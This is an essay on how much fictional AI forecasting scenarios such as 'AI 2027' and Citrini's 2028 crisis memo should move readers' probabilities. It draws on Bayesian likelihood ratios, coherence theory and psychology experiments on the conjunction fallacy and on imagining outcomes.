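Apart from what a story claims, the fact that it exists may also be evidence about whether its ending will happen. This depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that the story would exist if the ending is coming, divided by the probability that it would exist if the ending isn't. By Bayes' theorem, a reader multiplies the prior odds on the ending by this ratio to get the new odds.

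Suppose a reader gives an ending a probability of 0.20, or odds of 1 to 4, and an editor then asks a skilled author for a plausible story that reaches it. The author will nearly always succeed, say with probability 0.95 if the ending is coming and 0.90 if it isn't. Dividing the first probability by the second gives a ratio of only 1.06, so the story should raise the reader's probability to about 0.21. Now suppose an author writes forward with no target, and the story would reach the ending with probability 0.6 if it is coming and 0.3 if it isn't. The ratio is then 2, so a story that reaches the ending should raise the reader's probability to 0.33.

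| What the reader learns | If the ending is coming | If it is not | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An author told to reach the ending succeeds | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 0.21 |
| An author told to reach the ending fails | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| An untargeted story arrives at the ending | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2.00 | 0.33 |
| An untargeted story ends somewhere else | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.13 |

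These numbers are invented, but the pattern in the first two rows is fairly general. If success is nearly certain either way, a success provides almost no information, but a failure can provide a good deal. The *AI 2027* team's failed attempts at a more robust happy ending may therefore be more informative than the happy ending it published.

Different parts of one scenario can also need different ratios. The *AI 2027* team chose superintelligence and its year before working out the path, so the story's arrival at superintelligence belongs in the first row. What the AI systems do afterwards is closer to the third row.

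The 0.6 and 0.3 apply only if the author has some skill at telling which futures are coming. An author who writes forward honestly but has no such skill would reach the ending equally often whether or not it is coming, and the ratio would be 1. The evidence is also weaker when readers see only a selected story. Suppose five authors write independently, with the same 0.6 and 0.3, and a magazine prints one story that reaches the dramatic ending if anybody writes one. The magazine will find one with probability 0.99 if the ending is coming and 0.83 if it isn't, so a reader who sees only the printed story should raise the probability of the ending from 0.20 to about 0.23.

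Even the ratio of 2 may count the same evidence twice. An author can't observe the future, so the story can carry information about it only through what the author already knows and believes. Suppose a reader learns that the author expects the ending and, allowing for the author's expertise, raises its probability from 0.20 to 0.33. If the reader then reads the story and doubles the odds again, the probability rises to 0.50, even though the story only reflects an opinion the reader has already taken into account.

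Kokotajlo had been publishing his views on AI for years before *AI 2027*. Readers who already knew those views should change their beliefs in response to the story only if it adds something new, such as an argument or calculation they can check, or a report that the author changed their mind while writing. A change of mind is more interesting, because it means the exercise could have come out differently.

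### Coherence and the reliability of sources

Readers often trust a scenario because its parts fit together. Philosophers who study when a good fit is a sign of truth usually start with C. I. Lewis's 1946 example of unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Each witness could have told many different false stories, so their agreement would be very unlikely unless they were telling the truth. But each witness must have at least a little credibility to begin with. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, Erik Olsson proved in 2002 that if each report alone leaves the story's probability unchanged, and the witnesses do not influence one another, all the reports together leave it unchanged too.

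Bovens and Hartmann, in *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, put this into one formula. They consider *n* claims, each from its own source. A source reports its claim with probability *p* if the claim is true and *q* if it is false, and *x* is *q*/*p*. Let *a*₀ be the prior probability that all the claims are true, *a*₁ that exactly one is false, and so on. After all the reports have come in, the probability that every claim is true is

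*a*₀ / (*a*₀ + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + … + *a*ₙ*x*ⁿ)

In their example, police are looking for a corpse in Tokyo and have divided the map into 100 equally likely squares. One source reports that the corpse is in squares 41 to 60, and another reports squares 51 to 70. The reports overlap in ten squares, so *a*₀ is 0.10, *a*₁ is 0.20 and *a*₂ is 0.70. Suppose each source is four times as likely to make its report if the report is true than if it is false, so that *x* is 0.25. The probability that the corpse is in the shared squares then rises from 0.10 to 0.52. If the sources had instead named squares 50 to 60 and 51 to 61, their reports would have been more coherent, and the probability would have risen to 0.63.

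If the sources are flipping coins, *x* is 1 and the probability stays at 0.10 in both cases, however neatly the reports agree.

The formula also assumes that the sources are independent. Suppose the second source has read the first one's statement and picks squares that overlap with it. The probability then stays at 0.25, the value from the first report alone. A scenario's author is in much the same position. A competent author revises each part until it fits the others, so the finished story's coherence is mainly evidence of careful editing. Coherence would be stronger evidence for the story if different people had forecast computing power, politics and AI's abilities without seeing one another's work, and their forecasts had fitted together.

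Adding a claim can make a story more coherent but less probable. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one person says that Tweety is a bird and another says that Tweety cannot fly. These claims fit together poorly until a third person says that Tweety is a penguin. The three claims are more coherent than the original two, but they are less probable as a set because all three must be true. The standard reply is that the third person's report is new evidence, which can make the larger set more believable than the smaller set was before the report. This reply does not apply to a scenario writer who invents a detail to explain a gap in the plot, because the invention is not evidence.

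Bovens and Hartmann in 2003 and Olsson in 2005 proved that no measure of coherence guarantees that a more coherent set of claims is more probable, even when the sources are independent, credible and equally reliable. Coherence is still a useful check, because a scenario that requires more chips than its factories can make has to be revised.

There is one respectable reason for believing a more detailed report more. A reader who doesn't know how reliable a source is can learn about that from the details. Jarvstad and Hahn (2009), in *Unreliable Sources and the Conjunction Fallacy*, set out Bovens and Hartmann's model of this. A source has an even chance of being reliable, in which case it reports only what is true. Otherwise it flips a coin over each claim. Suppose such a source makes one claim with a prior probability of 0.1. The reader should now give that claim 0.25. Suppose a different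 source makes the same claim and also an unrelated one with a prior probability of 0.9. The reader should give the two claims together 0.33, because the likely claim makes it more probable that this source is reliable. Hartmann and Meijs (2010), in *Walter the Banker*, likewise argue that it can be rational to give two suitably chosen claims together a higher probability than one of them. (As an account of how people actually judge such claims, the model did poorly in Jarvstad and Hahn's small experiment.)

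The conjunction rule still holds, because the reader is comparing reports from two sources. Once the second source has made both claims, the unlikely claim alone has a probability of 0.34, slightly higher than the probability that both claims are true.

For AI scenarios, the model supports the common intuition that an author who gets the early years right deserves more trust about the later ones, but only if an unreliable author would often have got those early details wrong. If every author would include the likely claim, reliable or not, it is no evidence of the source's reliability, and the probability of the pair falls to 0.23. The same is true of accurate facts about the present, which any writer can look up.

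### Showing that a path exists

A story can also be useful to readers who think its ending is impossible. Philosophers call an account that addresses this doubt a how-possibly explanation, because it shows how something could happen without showing that it will. Nick Tarleton raised this point in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, using the example of the United States and the Soviet Union suspending diplomatic relations. Suppose that a Soviet invasion of Poland is the only likely cause, that nobody has thought of it, and that anyone who hears of it immediately sees that it is fairly likely. Forecasters who read a description that includes the invasion then know something that those who read only about the suspension don't, and can reasonably give a higher probability. The difference comes from failing to think of the invasion beforehand rather than from an error in arithmetic.

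Another commenter, Hastings, gave the example of a 180-digit number. Few people could say whether one of its factors begins with 2, because finding the factors would take years of computing. But if someone names such a factor, a computer can quickly check it by division. Naming the factor makes the claim easy to check, and checking it justifies the extra confidence. A reader can check the energy figures for Zealand in much the same way, but cannot check a scene in which a president ignores his advisers.

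A how-possibly explanation can raise a reader's probability for an ending only up to a limit. A reader might think there is a 50% chance that any path to the ending exists and a 20% chance of the ending if one does, which gives the ending a 10% chance overall. A convincing story might raise the first figure to 90%, and the overall chance would rise to 18%. Ten more stories could not raise it above 20%, because they are all evidence only that a path exists. A reader who never doubted that a path existed has no reason to change their estimate.

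A writer can hide an impossible step in the path by passing over it quickly, and the better the writer, the harder the step is to notice. The reader who went from 50% to 90% was assuming that stories about impossible endings usually fail to convince.

### The likeliest year and the middle year

The date in a scenario has a problem of its own, because the modal year can come well before the median. The two coincide if the probabilities are symmetrical, but forecasts of new technology usually have a long tail of later years. An invented forecast shows the effect:

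| Year superintelligence arrives | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2028 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 2029 | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| 2030 | 0.10 | 0.57 |
| 2031 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| 2032 to 2035 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Later or never | 0.20 | 1.00 |

The modal year is 2027 and the median is 2030. A forecaster with these beliefs could honestly set a story in 2027, because it is the most likely single year, and still think there is an 80% chance that superintelligence comes later or not at all.

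*Thoughts on AI 2027*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published as one writer's own view, gives a real example of the same gap. Forecasts on the prediction sites Metaculus and Manifold peaked around the end of 2027 but had medians in 2031. The essayist's modal timeline has humanity losing control in 2028, but the essayist still thinks the *AI 2027* story is "unrealistically smooth" and explains why modal stories tend to be early.

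An author who always chooses the most plausible next step will write a scenario that nothing unusual interrupts. People come to expect building projects to finish on time in the same way, an error that psychologists call the planning fallacy. But a superpower may attack its neighbour, a government may put heavy tariffs on chips, or the head of an important company may turn out to be a criminal. Some surprises, such as a hardware breakthrough, speed up progress, but not by as much as the worst ones can delay it. If superintelligence is two years away, good luck can bring it forward by two years at most, while a war or a strict treaty could delay it by decades.

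Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's figures, for example, imply about a 38% chance of avoiding all five of their derailments. If the derailments are independent, that is more than twice the chance of any other single combination, so a writer looking for the most likely history would leave every derailment out. But the same figures imply a 62% chance that at least one happens. These are chances of missing 2043, not of slipping by a year or two, and other people would choose different numbers, but the effect doesn't depend on the exact values.

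Kaufman recommends breaking a forecast into steps to counter the planning fallacy, whereas MIRI's essayist blames the fallacy on going step by step. Both can be right, because Kaufman estimates the chance of failure at each step and includes it in the total, while the writer of a single story follows one branch and leaves out the rest.

The objection has limits. The *AI 2027* team did try to include some improbable events. Extrapolating from past progress also allows for some disruption, because the trend of the early 2020s includes a pandemic. Such a forecast leaves out only delays that are worse or more frequent than those in the trend. A shock also might not slow AI down. For example, a government that fears losing a war might spend heavily on AI.

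Adding shocks to the story is an awkward remedy. MIRI's essayist notes that a few strange, important events would make a scenario more realistic overall but less realistic in its specifics, since those exact events probably won't happen. Lifland similarly told Filan that each such event gives critics something to mock. An author can avoid this problem by giving the median and the range beside the modal story.

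The essayist also predicted that *AI 2027* would seem too fast in hindsight because it had left out some unlikely event that happened anyway. The warning is fair, but it could be used to excuse almost any delay. The excuse is valid only if somebody can identify the event that caused the delay. If there was no such event and AI improved more slowly than *AI 2027* predicted, the scenario's estimate of the ordinary pace of progress was wrong.

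## Experiments on whether detail makes a story more believable

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that people take *AI 2027* too seriously because it is so vivid. It reminds him of "Linda", a question that two psychologists used to demonstrate the conjunction fallacy, in which people often judge a detailed description more probable than a vaguer one that it implies. Marcus writes that people love concrete scenarios but "aren't so good at estimating probabilities therefrom".

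He thinks narrative technique does most of the work in *AI 2027*, and the novelist Ewan Morrison helped him pick out examples. When the story ought to explain how a more powerful AI works, for instance, it moves to politics, and the reader hears about the new system through a briefing for the president. But Marcus offers no data on readers, so his charge depends on the experiments behind the Linda remark. (His own estimate for the dark ending is about 4 in 100 billion. He multiplied eight chances of 5% as if they were independent, which is the multiple-stage fallacy in a very pure form.)

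### Linda, and the forecasters in Istanbul

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a woman named Linda as 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She had majored in philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. People then ranked eight statements about her by probability. One was that she is a bank teller, and another was that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement.

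By the conjunction rule, the second statement can't be more probable than the first. But 89% of 88 undergraduates ranked it higher, as did 90% of 53 graduate and medical students who had taken statistics and 85% of 32 doctoral students in decision science at Stanford's business school. This was a within-group test, so each person saw both statements and could have compared them.

Tversky and Kahneman suspected that people had missed the comparison in a list of eight items, so they tried what they called "increasingly desperate manipulations" to make it obvious.

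| Version of the question | Who answered | Favoured the feminist bank teller |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the more probable of the two statements | 142 undergraduates | 85% |
| Rate both, with the first reworded as "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 undergraduates | 57% |
| Pick the statement you would bet on to win $10 | 60 undergraduates | 56% |
| Rate both statements | 64 graduate students with several statistics courses | 36% |

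The feminist detail made the statement about Linda seem more probable because it fitted the description people had just read. When Tversky and Kahneman left out that description and called her only "a 31-year-old woman", almost everyone obeyed the conjunction rule, so detail alone did not cause the error.

A detail can also make a story more believable by supplying a cause. Two groups of about 85 students read about a Mr P., a secretive importer with a conviction for smuggling, and ranked what the police might conclude about him. One group's list included the conclusion that he had killed an employee, and the other group's version added that he did it "to prevent him from talking to the police". On average, students ranked the killing higher when the motive was given. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive tends to have this effect if it explains the act, seems fairly likely in itself and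 is not the first thing that comes to mind. A scenario writer looking for a good plot would probably choose motives that meet similar conditions.

The next experiments tested forecasts by comparing separate groups: some people saw only the outcome, and others saw the outcome with a cause. The first sample was 245 undergraduates. The second was 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, most of them professional analysts, many of whom had used scenarios in their work. Everyone chose from nine probabilities, from less than 0.01% to 50% or more. The figures are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers.

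| Sample | Outcome in 1983 | Outcome alone | Added cause | Outcome with cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | 2.2% | A California earthquake | 3.1% |
| Forecasters | The United States and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | 0.14% | A Soviet invasion of Poland | 0.47% |
| Forecasters | American oil consumption falls 30% | 0.22% | A dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.36% |

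Forecasters who read the longer Polish story, which included the invasion, gave it more than three times the probability that other forecasters gave its ending alone. They still put the whole story at less than 1 in 200. Adding a cause made a very unlikely event seem somewhat less unlikely, but the forecasters still didn't expect it to happen.

No forecaster contradicted himself, because nobody saw both versions, and those who read only about the break may not have thought of an invasion. The oil result fits this explanation rather well. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that the cause made less difference there because a large drop in oil use already makes people think of higher prices. The explanation does not work for the Linda problem, where people saw both statements.

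Still, Tversky and Kahneman argue that the between-group design is closer to everyday life, where people seldom see the bare outcome and the detailed version side by side. Most readers of *AI 2027* don't see the two side by side either.

### What people take the question to mean

Tversky and Kahneman also found that the error was much rarer when they asked for counts rather than percentages. They first asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Of 147 students, 65% gave the second group the higher figure. When they asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25% of 117 students made the error.

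In *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999) think this happens because "how many" is clearer than "how probable". In ordinary speech, "probable" can also mean plausible or believable. Someone who has just read a paragraph about Linda's politics will reasonably assume it is relevant and look for a meaning of "probable" that makes use of it. If people are judging how believable a description is, the conjunction rule doesn't apply to their answers.

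Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave the Linda question to 18 students in Munich, and 15 broke the conjunction rule. The students then explained "probability" as if to someone who did not know the word, and only seven of their 39 explanations were mathematical. Another 20 students read about 200 women who fitted Linda's description. They estimated how many were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers, and none broke the rule. In Salzburg, three of 23 students broke it when asked how many of the women were in each group, but 16 of 24 did when asked for the probability that a woman chosen at random from the 200 was a bank teller.

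If this is right, a reader who calls *AI 2027* "likely" may mean only that the story is credible. That reader has made no mistake about probability, but an official who has to plan for AI still needs to know whether the reader meant credible or probable.

Kahneman disagreed, arguing that when each person sees both groups of women, counting makes it easy to notice that one group contains the other. When he and Tversky had different people count each group in 1996, the effect returned. Hertwig replied that "bank tellers and active feminists" can mean everyone who is either one, just as "we invited friends and colleagues" does not mean only the colleagues who are also friends. In a Munich experiment with 30 students per group, the average estimates per 1,000 women were 132 "bank tellers", 337 "bank tellers and active feminists", and 125 "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement".

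Hertwig and Kahneman then ran an "adversarial collaboration", in which they agreed on the tests in advance and a third psychologist, Barbara Mellers, collected the data. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) reports three experiments in which separate groups estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted a description. Hertwig expected the wording "bank tellers and are" to remove the ambiguity and, with it, the conjunction effect, while Kahneman expected the effect to remain. The experiments also varied how many unrelated categories, such as high school teachers, each person estimated.

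| Unrelated categories | People per group, on average | Bank tellers | Both, with "and" | Both, with "and are" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 108 | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| None | 96 | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| Five, ranked before estimating | 40 | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |

Kahneman's prediction held when people also had other categories to estimate and Hertwig's held when they didn't, which neither had expected. Kahneman argued that people who see a single description read its wording carefully, while people who see several compare Linda with a typical member of each. Hertwig noticed that the five extra categories had lowered the estimate for bank tellers but left the estimate for feminist bank tellers about the same. An experimenter could therefore make the effect appear or disappear by choosing which categories to add. Hertwig conceded that ambiguity was only one cause of the effect, and Kahneman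 conceded that some conditions override the intuition behind it.

If comparison encourages the error, showing readers several scenarios side by side may not protect them from it. This is a guess, because a list of occupations is not much like a set of contrasting futures.

Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated the collaboration's work with 1,032 people and a preregistered plan. They found the effect for Linda and no support for the ambiguity explanation, but they found no effect for James, a rebellious college dropout from a bohemian family. Mellers and colleagues had also used James, with mixed results. FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, classes the 2021 outcome as mixed. So the effect is real for some descriptions,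 but adding a fitting detail does not reliably produce it.

Other researchers have blocked the misreadings one at a time, as the psychologist Katya Tentori describes in her review *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?*. Some people might take "bank teller" to mean "bank teller and not a feminist", so experimenters listed that as a separate option. Because "probable" is vague, they had people bet real money on future events. One team also reminded bettors that they would win only if both events happened. The error became less common each time but remained widespread. Tentori concludes that a carefully worded question on a suitable subject can still mislead people in more than half of their judgments. Her own theory depends on the fallacy being genuine, but errors in bets for money are hard to blame on a misunderstood word.

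### Evidential support mistaken for probability

*Probability, Confirmation, and the Conjunction Fallacy* (Crupi, Fitelson and Tentori, 2007) argues that people who commit the conjunction fallacy often correctly judge how much the evidence raises a claim's probability, but then give that as their answer about how probable the claim is.

An invented population shows how evidential support and probability can differ. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 women are bank tellers and 2,000 are feminists, and that feminists are as common among bank tellers as among everyone else, so that 100 women are both. Linda's description fits 20% of the feminists and 2% of the other women, whether or not they are bank tellers. It therefore fits 560 women, including 28 bank tellers, 20 of whom are feminists. The description leaves the probability that Linda is a bank teller at 5%, but raises the probability that she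 is a feminist bank teller from 1% to 3.6%. She is still more likely to be a bank teller than a feminist bank teller, even though the description strongly supports only the claim that she is both.

Tentori, Crupi and Russo (2013) ran four studies to separate support from probability. In one, people read that O. has a degree in violin performance and chose the most probable of three statements about him:

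- O. is an expert mountaineer.
- O. is an expert mountaineer and gives music lessons.
- O. is an expert mountaineer and owns an umbrella.

Most people agreed that O. was more likely to own an umbrella than to give music lessons, since almost everybody owns an umbrella. But O.'s violin degree is much stronger evidence for giving music lessons than for owning an umbrella. Of the people who wrongly chose one of the longer statements, 83% chose the one with the music lessons. In a similar question about a Swiss person, 79% of the wrong answers went to "can ski" and 21% to "has a driving license".

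This is a problem for the partial defence based on source reliability, which holds that a likely detail makes people trust the source more and so believe the rest of its report. If so, people should make more errors with the umbrella, because it is the likelier detail. The defence may work better for *AI 2027* than for Linda, because readers of *AI 2027* know who wrote it and can check some of its claims, while the statements about Linda have no identified source.

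The theory of evidential support also has problems. Chung, Dorst and colleagues (2025), in *The conjunction fallacy*, point out that the supported details in Tentori's experiments were also relevant to the conversation. Someone who has just heard about a violin degree may well be wondering about music, but not about umbrellas. Busemeyer, Wang and colleagues, in *The conjunction fallacy, confirmation, and quantum theory*, defend another account, which uses the probability rules of quantum theory.

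Whether support or relevance explains the effect, the details to be careful about are those that seem to follow from what the reader already knows. Suppose a scenario says that a company's AI automates most of its research by a certain month. News that AI now writes a lot of code strongly supports that claim, but the claim may still be improbable because the month is so specific. A reader who treats the strength of the support as a probability will be too confident, even though the evidence is real. An unrelated detail, such as the weather on the day of a launch, lowers the story's probability only a little and does little to convince anyone.

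### From one sentence to a long scenario

These experiments support part of Marcus's charge. Many people judge a description more probable when it includes a detail that fits, even after experimenters have controlled for the obvious misreadings. It is harder to say whether the same thing happens to people who read *AI 2027*.

Most of the experimenters added a single detail chosen to fit the story. A long scenario contains many details, and some will strike a reader as absurd. When Tversky and Kahneman combined clashing details, such as a man being bored by music and playing jazz as a hobby, people judged the pair less probable than either part. The race ending of *AI 2027* includes bioengineered creatures that resemble humans about as much as corgis resemble wolves. Marcus found that ending terrifying but did not believe it. Tversky and Kahneman also say that they designed their problems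 to produce errors, so the percentages don't show how common the error is elsewhere.

The experiments also asked about the whole description, while the worry about AI scenarios is mostly about the ending. The Istanbul forecasters who read about Poland gave 0.47% to the invasion and the break in relations together. Nobody then asked them about the break alone. If they were consistent, they would have said at least 0.47%, but Tversky and Kahneman did not check. It is possible to find a story convincing as a story and go on giving its ending the same probability as before. (Experiments in which people imagine an outcome and then judge it come closer to the point.)

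Unlike the sentence about Poland, a scenario can also contain arguments, so a reader who becomes more confident after studying the supplements to *AI 2027* may have good reason to be.

An experiment to test Marcus's charge would need at least three randomly assigned groups. One would read only a statement of the ending, another the reasons for expecting it as a plain argument, and the third the same reasons inside a story. Everyone would estimate the probability of the ending right after reading and again some weeks later. Comparing the first two groups' estimates would show the effect of the arguments. Marcus's charge concerns what the narrative adds, which would be measured by the difference between the argument and story groups. The Linda experiments cannot measure this because they had no group that read an argument.

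A story can also persuade people to pay attention to a risk, worry about it or demand a law without changing how likely they think it is. Marcus mostly approves of what he sees as the aim of *AI 2027*, which is to frighten people into acting, but he wishes they took its forecast less seriously. An experiment that measured only concern about AI or support for regulation would not show whether a story had changed how likely people thought the risk was.

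### A memo from June 2028

On Sunday 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, an American firm that James van Geelen founded in 2023, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* with Alap Shah. This story about AI is written as a memo to investors dated June 2028, when unemployment has just reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 index of American shares has fallen 38% from its October 2026 peak. Readers could act on the story within minutes, and their actions affected prices.

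Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, summarises the events that lead to the memo's outcome. AI agents replace software engineers, financial advisers and middle managers. Companies spend the savings on more AI, which causes more layoffs. Former high earners stop paying their mortgages. Software companies default on their debts because their customers' coding agents can now build the software those customers used to rent.

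OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* reproduces the memo's preface, which calls the memo "a scenario, not a prediction". The memo started from the question of what would happen if optimism about AI turned out to be right and that was bad for investors. That question already implied a market crash of some kind, so the memo's endpoint was chosen in advance.

On Monday the S&P 500 fell 1% and the Dow Jones index fell 821 points, or 1.7%. According to Trading Economics' *Wall Street Slumps on AI Angst and Tariff Turmoil* (2026), American Express fell 7.2% and IBM 13.1%. The newsletter writer Linas reports in *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis* that DoorDash fell 6.6% and the investment firm KKR 9%, and attributes the Dow's entire fall to the memo. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) describes the memo as only part of the cause, but says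 this may be the first such fall that self-published fiction helped cause.

The caution is sensible because other news came out around the same time. On Saturday, President Trump had said he would raise a new tariff on imports from 10% to 15%, which PBS's *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs* (2026) lists first among the causes. On Monday, the AI company Anthropic announced that its coding tool could do much of the work of modernising programs in COBOL, an old language that many businesses still depend on. According to TheStreet's *Global Intelligence Crisis Takes the Market Down*, COBOL work is very profitable for IBM. IBM's fall, the largest of these, therefore had an obvious cause other than the memo.

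Investors had also been selling companies that AI might hurt before the memo existed. Choe (2026), in *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again*, reports that the S&P 500 fell 1.6% for that reason on 12 February, a larger drop than on the day after the memo came out.

The timing doesn't settle it either. The memo had been public since Sunday, but Sosnick (2026), in *Mr. Market’s Malign Mood*, noted with surprise that the S&P 500 opened roughly flat on Monday and rose briefly before it fell. Perhaps traders had already discounted the memo and something else worried them later in the morning, or perhaps they read it only once it had spread. The well-known investor Michael Burry had shared it, and Linas says 16 million people read it on X.

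The losses of particular companies are better evidence than the index. A tariff is not an obvious reason to sell shares in DoorDash, a food-delivery company, and the memo had singled out delivery platforms as businesses that AI agents would damage. An analyst could compare the share prices of companies in the memo with those of similar companies it left out, minute by minute. But the authors presumably chose companies that AI already seemed to threaten, and nervous investors might have sold those anyway.

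If the memo caused the whole 1% fall, and shares would be worth 38% less in Citrini's world than outside it, investors would have needed to raise the probability of that world by only about 2.6 percentage points (1 ÷ 38). The true figure may be lower, because even traders who thought the memo was nonsense had reason to sell if they expected others to believe it. We also can't tell from the price whether those who believed the memo were responding to its vivid details or to its economic argument.

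The memo's critics mostly disputed its argument. Frank Flight of Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, remarked that economists struggle to predict employment even two months ahead, then challenged the memo's steps. According to Lichtenberg, Flight pointed out that job advertisements for software engineers were up 11% on the year before. He also argued that replacing office workers on that scale would take far more computing power, which would raise its price until people were again cheaper for some tasks. Demand could collapse as the memo describes, he said, only if the owners of AI spent almost none of their profits. Flight could make these objections because the memo set out a mechanism. He would have had much less to test if it had only claimed that AI will cause a crash.

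The memo also changed which scenarios some professionals would consider. Aberdeen Investments' *Global Macro Research* added one called "AI eats all the jobs" to its list of risks. It credited Citrini with the inspiration and tried to make the economics more consistent.

Prediction markets went further and turned the story into something people could score. As Octagon AI's *Will the Citrini scenario happen?* explains, the markets count the scenario as having happened if at least three of five economic conditions hold before July 2028. The conditions include unemployment above 10% and a fall of more than 30% in the S&P 500. A financial crisis unrelated to AI could produce both, so a "yes" would not by itself show that Citrini had been right about the cause.

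## Experiments on reasoning back from a fixed outcome

In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) reports an experiment in which 97 undergraduates imagined the result of the 1976 American presidential election before it took place. Some imagined Jimmy Carter winning and others Gerald Ford. The Carter group then thought a Carter victory more likely than the Ford group did, although the instruction to imagine it gave them no new information about the race.

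Like a backcast, this experiment began with a fixed ending. It also avoided a weakness of the work on the conjunction fallacy, because people judged the ending itself rather than a whole story that contained it.

Carroll's second experiment had mixed results. Another 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for the college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but they did not predict a better season record. In both experiments, some students also explained the outcome they had imagined, but this had no further effect. AI scenarios may well make their endings seem more likely to readers, then, since readers usually imagine the ending without having to explain it.

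### What explaining an outcome does to its odds

Psychologists have found similar effects in many other settings. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) describes the first demonstration, from 1977, in which people read the case histories of psychiatric patients and then explained why a patient might later have done something such as commit suicide or contribute to the Peace Corps. They knew the event was hypothetical but still came to think it more likely. In another experiment, people who had explained a theory about society remained more confident in it a week later. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 1985) mentions that people who imagined winning a contest or being arrested for a crime believed more strongly afterwards that it could happen to them.

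Koehler reviewed such experiments in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) and concluded that any task in which people treat a hypothesis as true makes them more confident in it. In a much more recent paper, Tešić and Hahn still describe the finding as consistent.

Hirt and Markman's first experiment shows how large the effect can be. They gave 307 students information about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter, including four answers that each had given on a test of risk-taking. Two of each firefighter's answers were risky and two were cautious, so the answers showed no relationship between risk-taking and success. Some students then explained why risk-takers might make better firefighters, others why they might make worse ones, and others why risk-taking might make no difference. A control group did mathematics problems. Everyone then estimated the real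 correlation between risk-taking and success, on a scale from −1 to 1, and gave reasons.

| What the students explained | Estimated correlation between risk-taking and success | Possible relationships mentioned in their reasons, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.32 | 1.55 |
| Risk-takers do better | 0.65 | 1.25 |
| Risk-takers do worse | −0.17 | 1.39 |
| Risk-taking makes no difference | 0.29 | 1.21 |

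The students' estimates can't have shifted only because explaining an outcome led them to good arguments they had overlooked, as a how-possibly explanation can. Students who explained opposite relationships moved in opposite directions from the control group's 0.32, so at least one group must have moved away from the truth. Their estimates moved after they wrote explanations that Hirt and Markman had assigned, and by the likelihood-ratio test such explanations are almost no evidence. The students were also about as confident in their estimates as the control group was.

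### Why rival outcomes drop out

Psychologists have proposed two closely related mechanisms. One is that people judge how likely an outcome is partly by how easily reasons for it come to mind. Someone who has just written down five reasons for an outcome remembers those five and has no similar list for the alternatives.

Koehler's account starts earlier, while the person is still working on the explanation. To explain an outcome, people temporarily assume that it is true and ask how well it fits the evidence. That assumption changes how they see the problem, how they evaluate each piece of evidence and what they look for next. Someone explaining how AI came to automate all research by 2030 might see a benchmark that AI systems have just solved as a milestone. The same person, explaining why automation took until 2050, might see it as an example of how little test scores had to do with real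 research. Either reading could be reasonable, but a person who works on only one of the explanations may never think of the other.

The reasons Hirt and Markman's students gave fit this account fairly well. Students who had explained one relationship mentioned 1.29 possible relationships on average, compared with 1.55 in the control group. Of those who had explained why risk-takers do worse, 76% mentioned that possibility when they justified their estimates, compared with 9% of those who had explained why risk-takers do better. The students therefore carried their explanation into the next task and searched less for alternatives.

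If ease of imagining makes an outcome seem likely, difficulty should have the opposite effect. Sherman and colleagues tested this by having students imagine that they had caught a disease. Imagining it made students think they were more likely to catch the disease when its symptoms were easy to picture, and less likely when the symptoms were hard to picture.

People can judge an outcome less likely because they struggle to picture it, even when the difficulty has nothing to do with its probability. This complicates the evidence from the *AI 2027* team's failed attempts to write a more robust happy ending. A team that has spent years thinking about AI takeover will probably find a treaty between rival governments harder to picture in detail than diplomats would. It would help to know whether the drafts failed because of a specific obstacle, such as the plot's lead of only a few months, or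 because nobody on the team knew how such negotiations go. The team did point to specific geopolitical assumptions, which makes the failure somewhat more informative.

### The "30 per cent" claim

Other researchers have used the same instruction to help people plan. They call treating an outcome as settled "prospective hindsight". The usual evidence for it is an experiment that Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington published in 1989.

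The psychologist Gary Klein popularized their finding among managers. In *Performing a Project Premortem*, Klein (2007) writes that prospective hindsight makes people 30% better able to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes". Collins, in *The premortem*, points out that this differs from what Mitchell and her colleagues measured. They counted the reasons people gave for an event, and people who imagined that it had certainly occurred gave about 30% more than people who considered that it might occur. Klein added the word "correctly", though Mitchell and her colleagues did not assess how good the reasons were.

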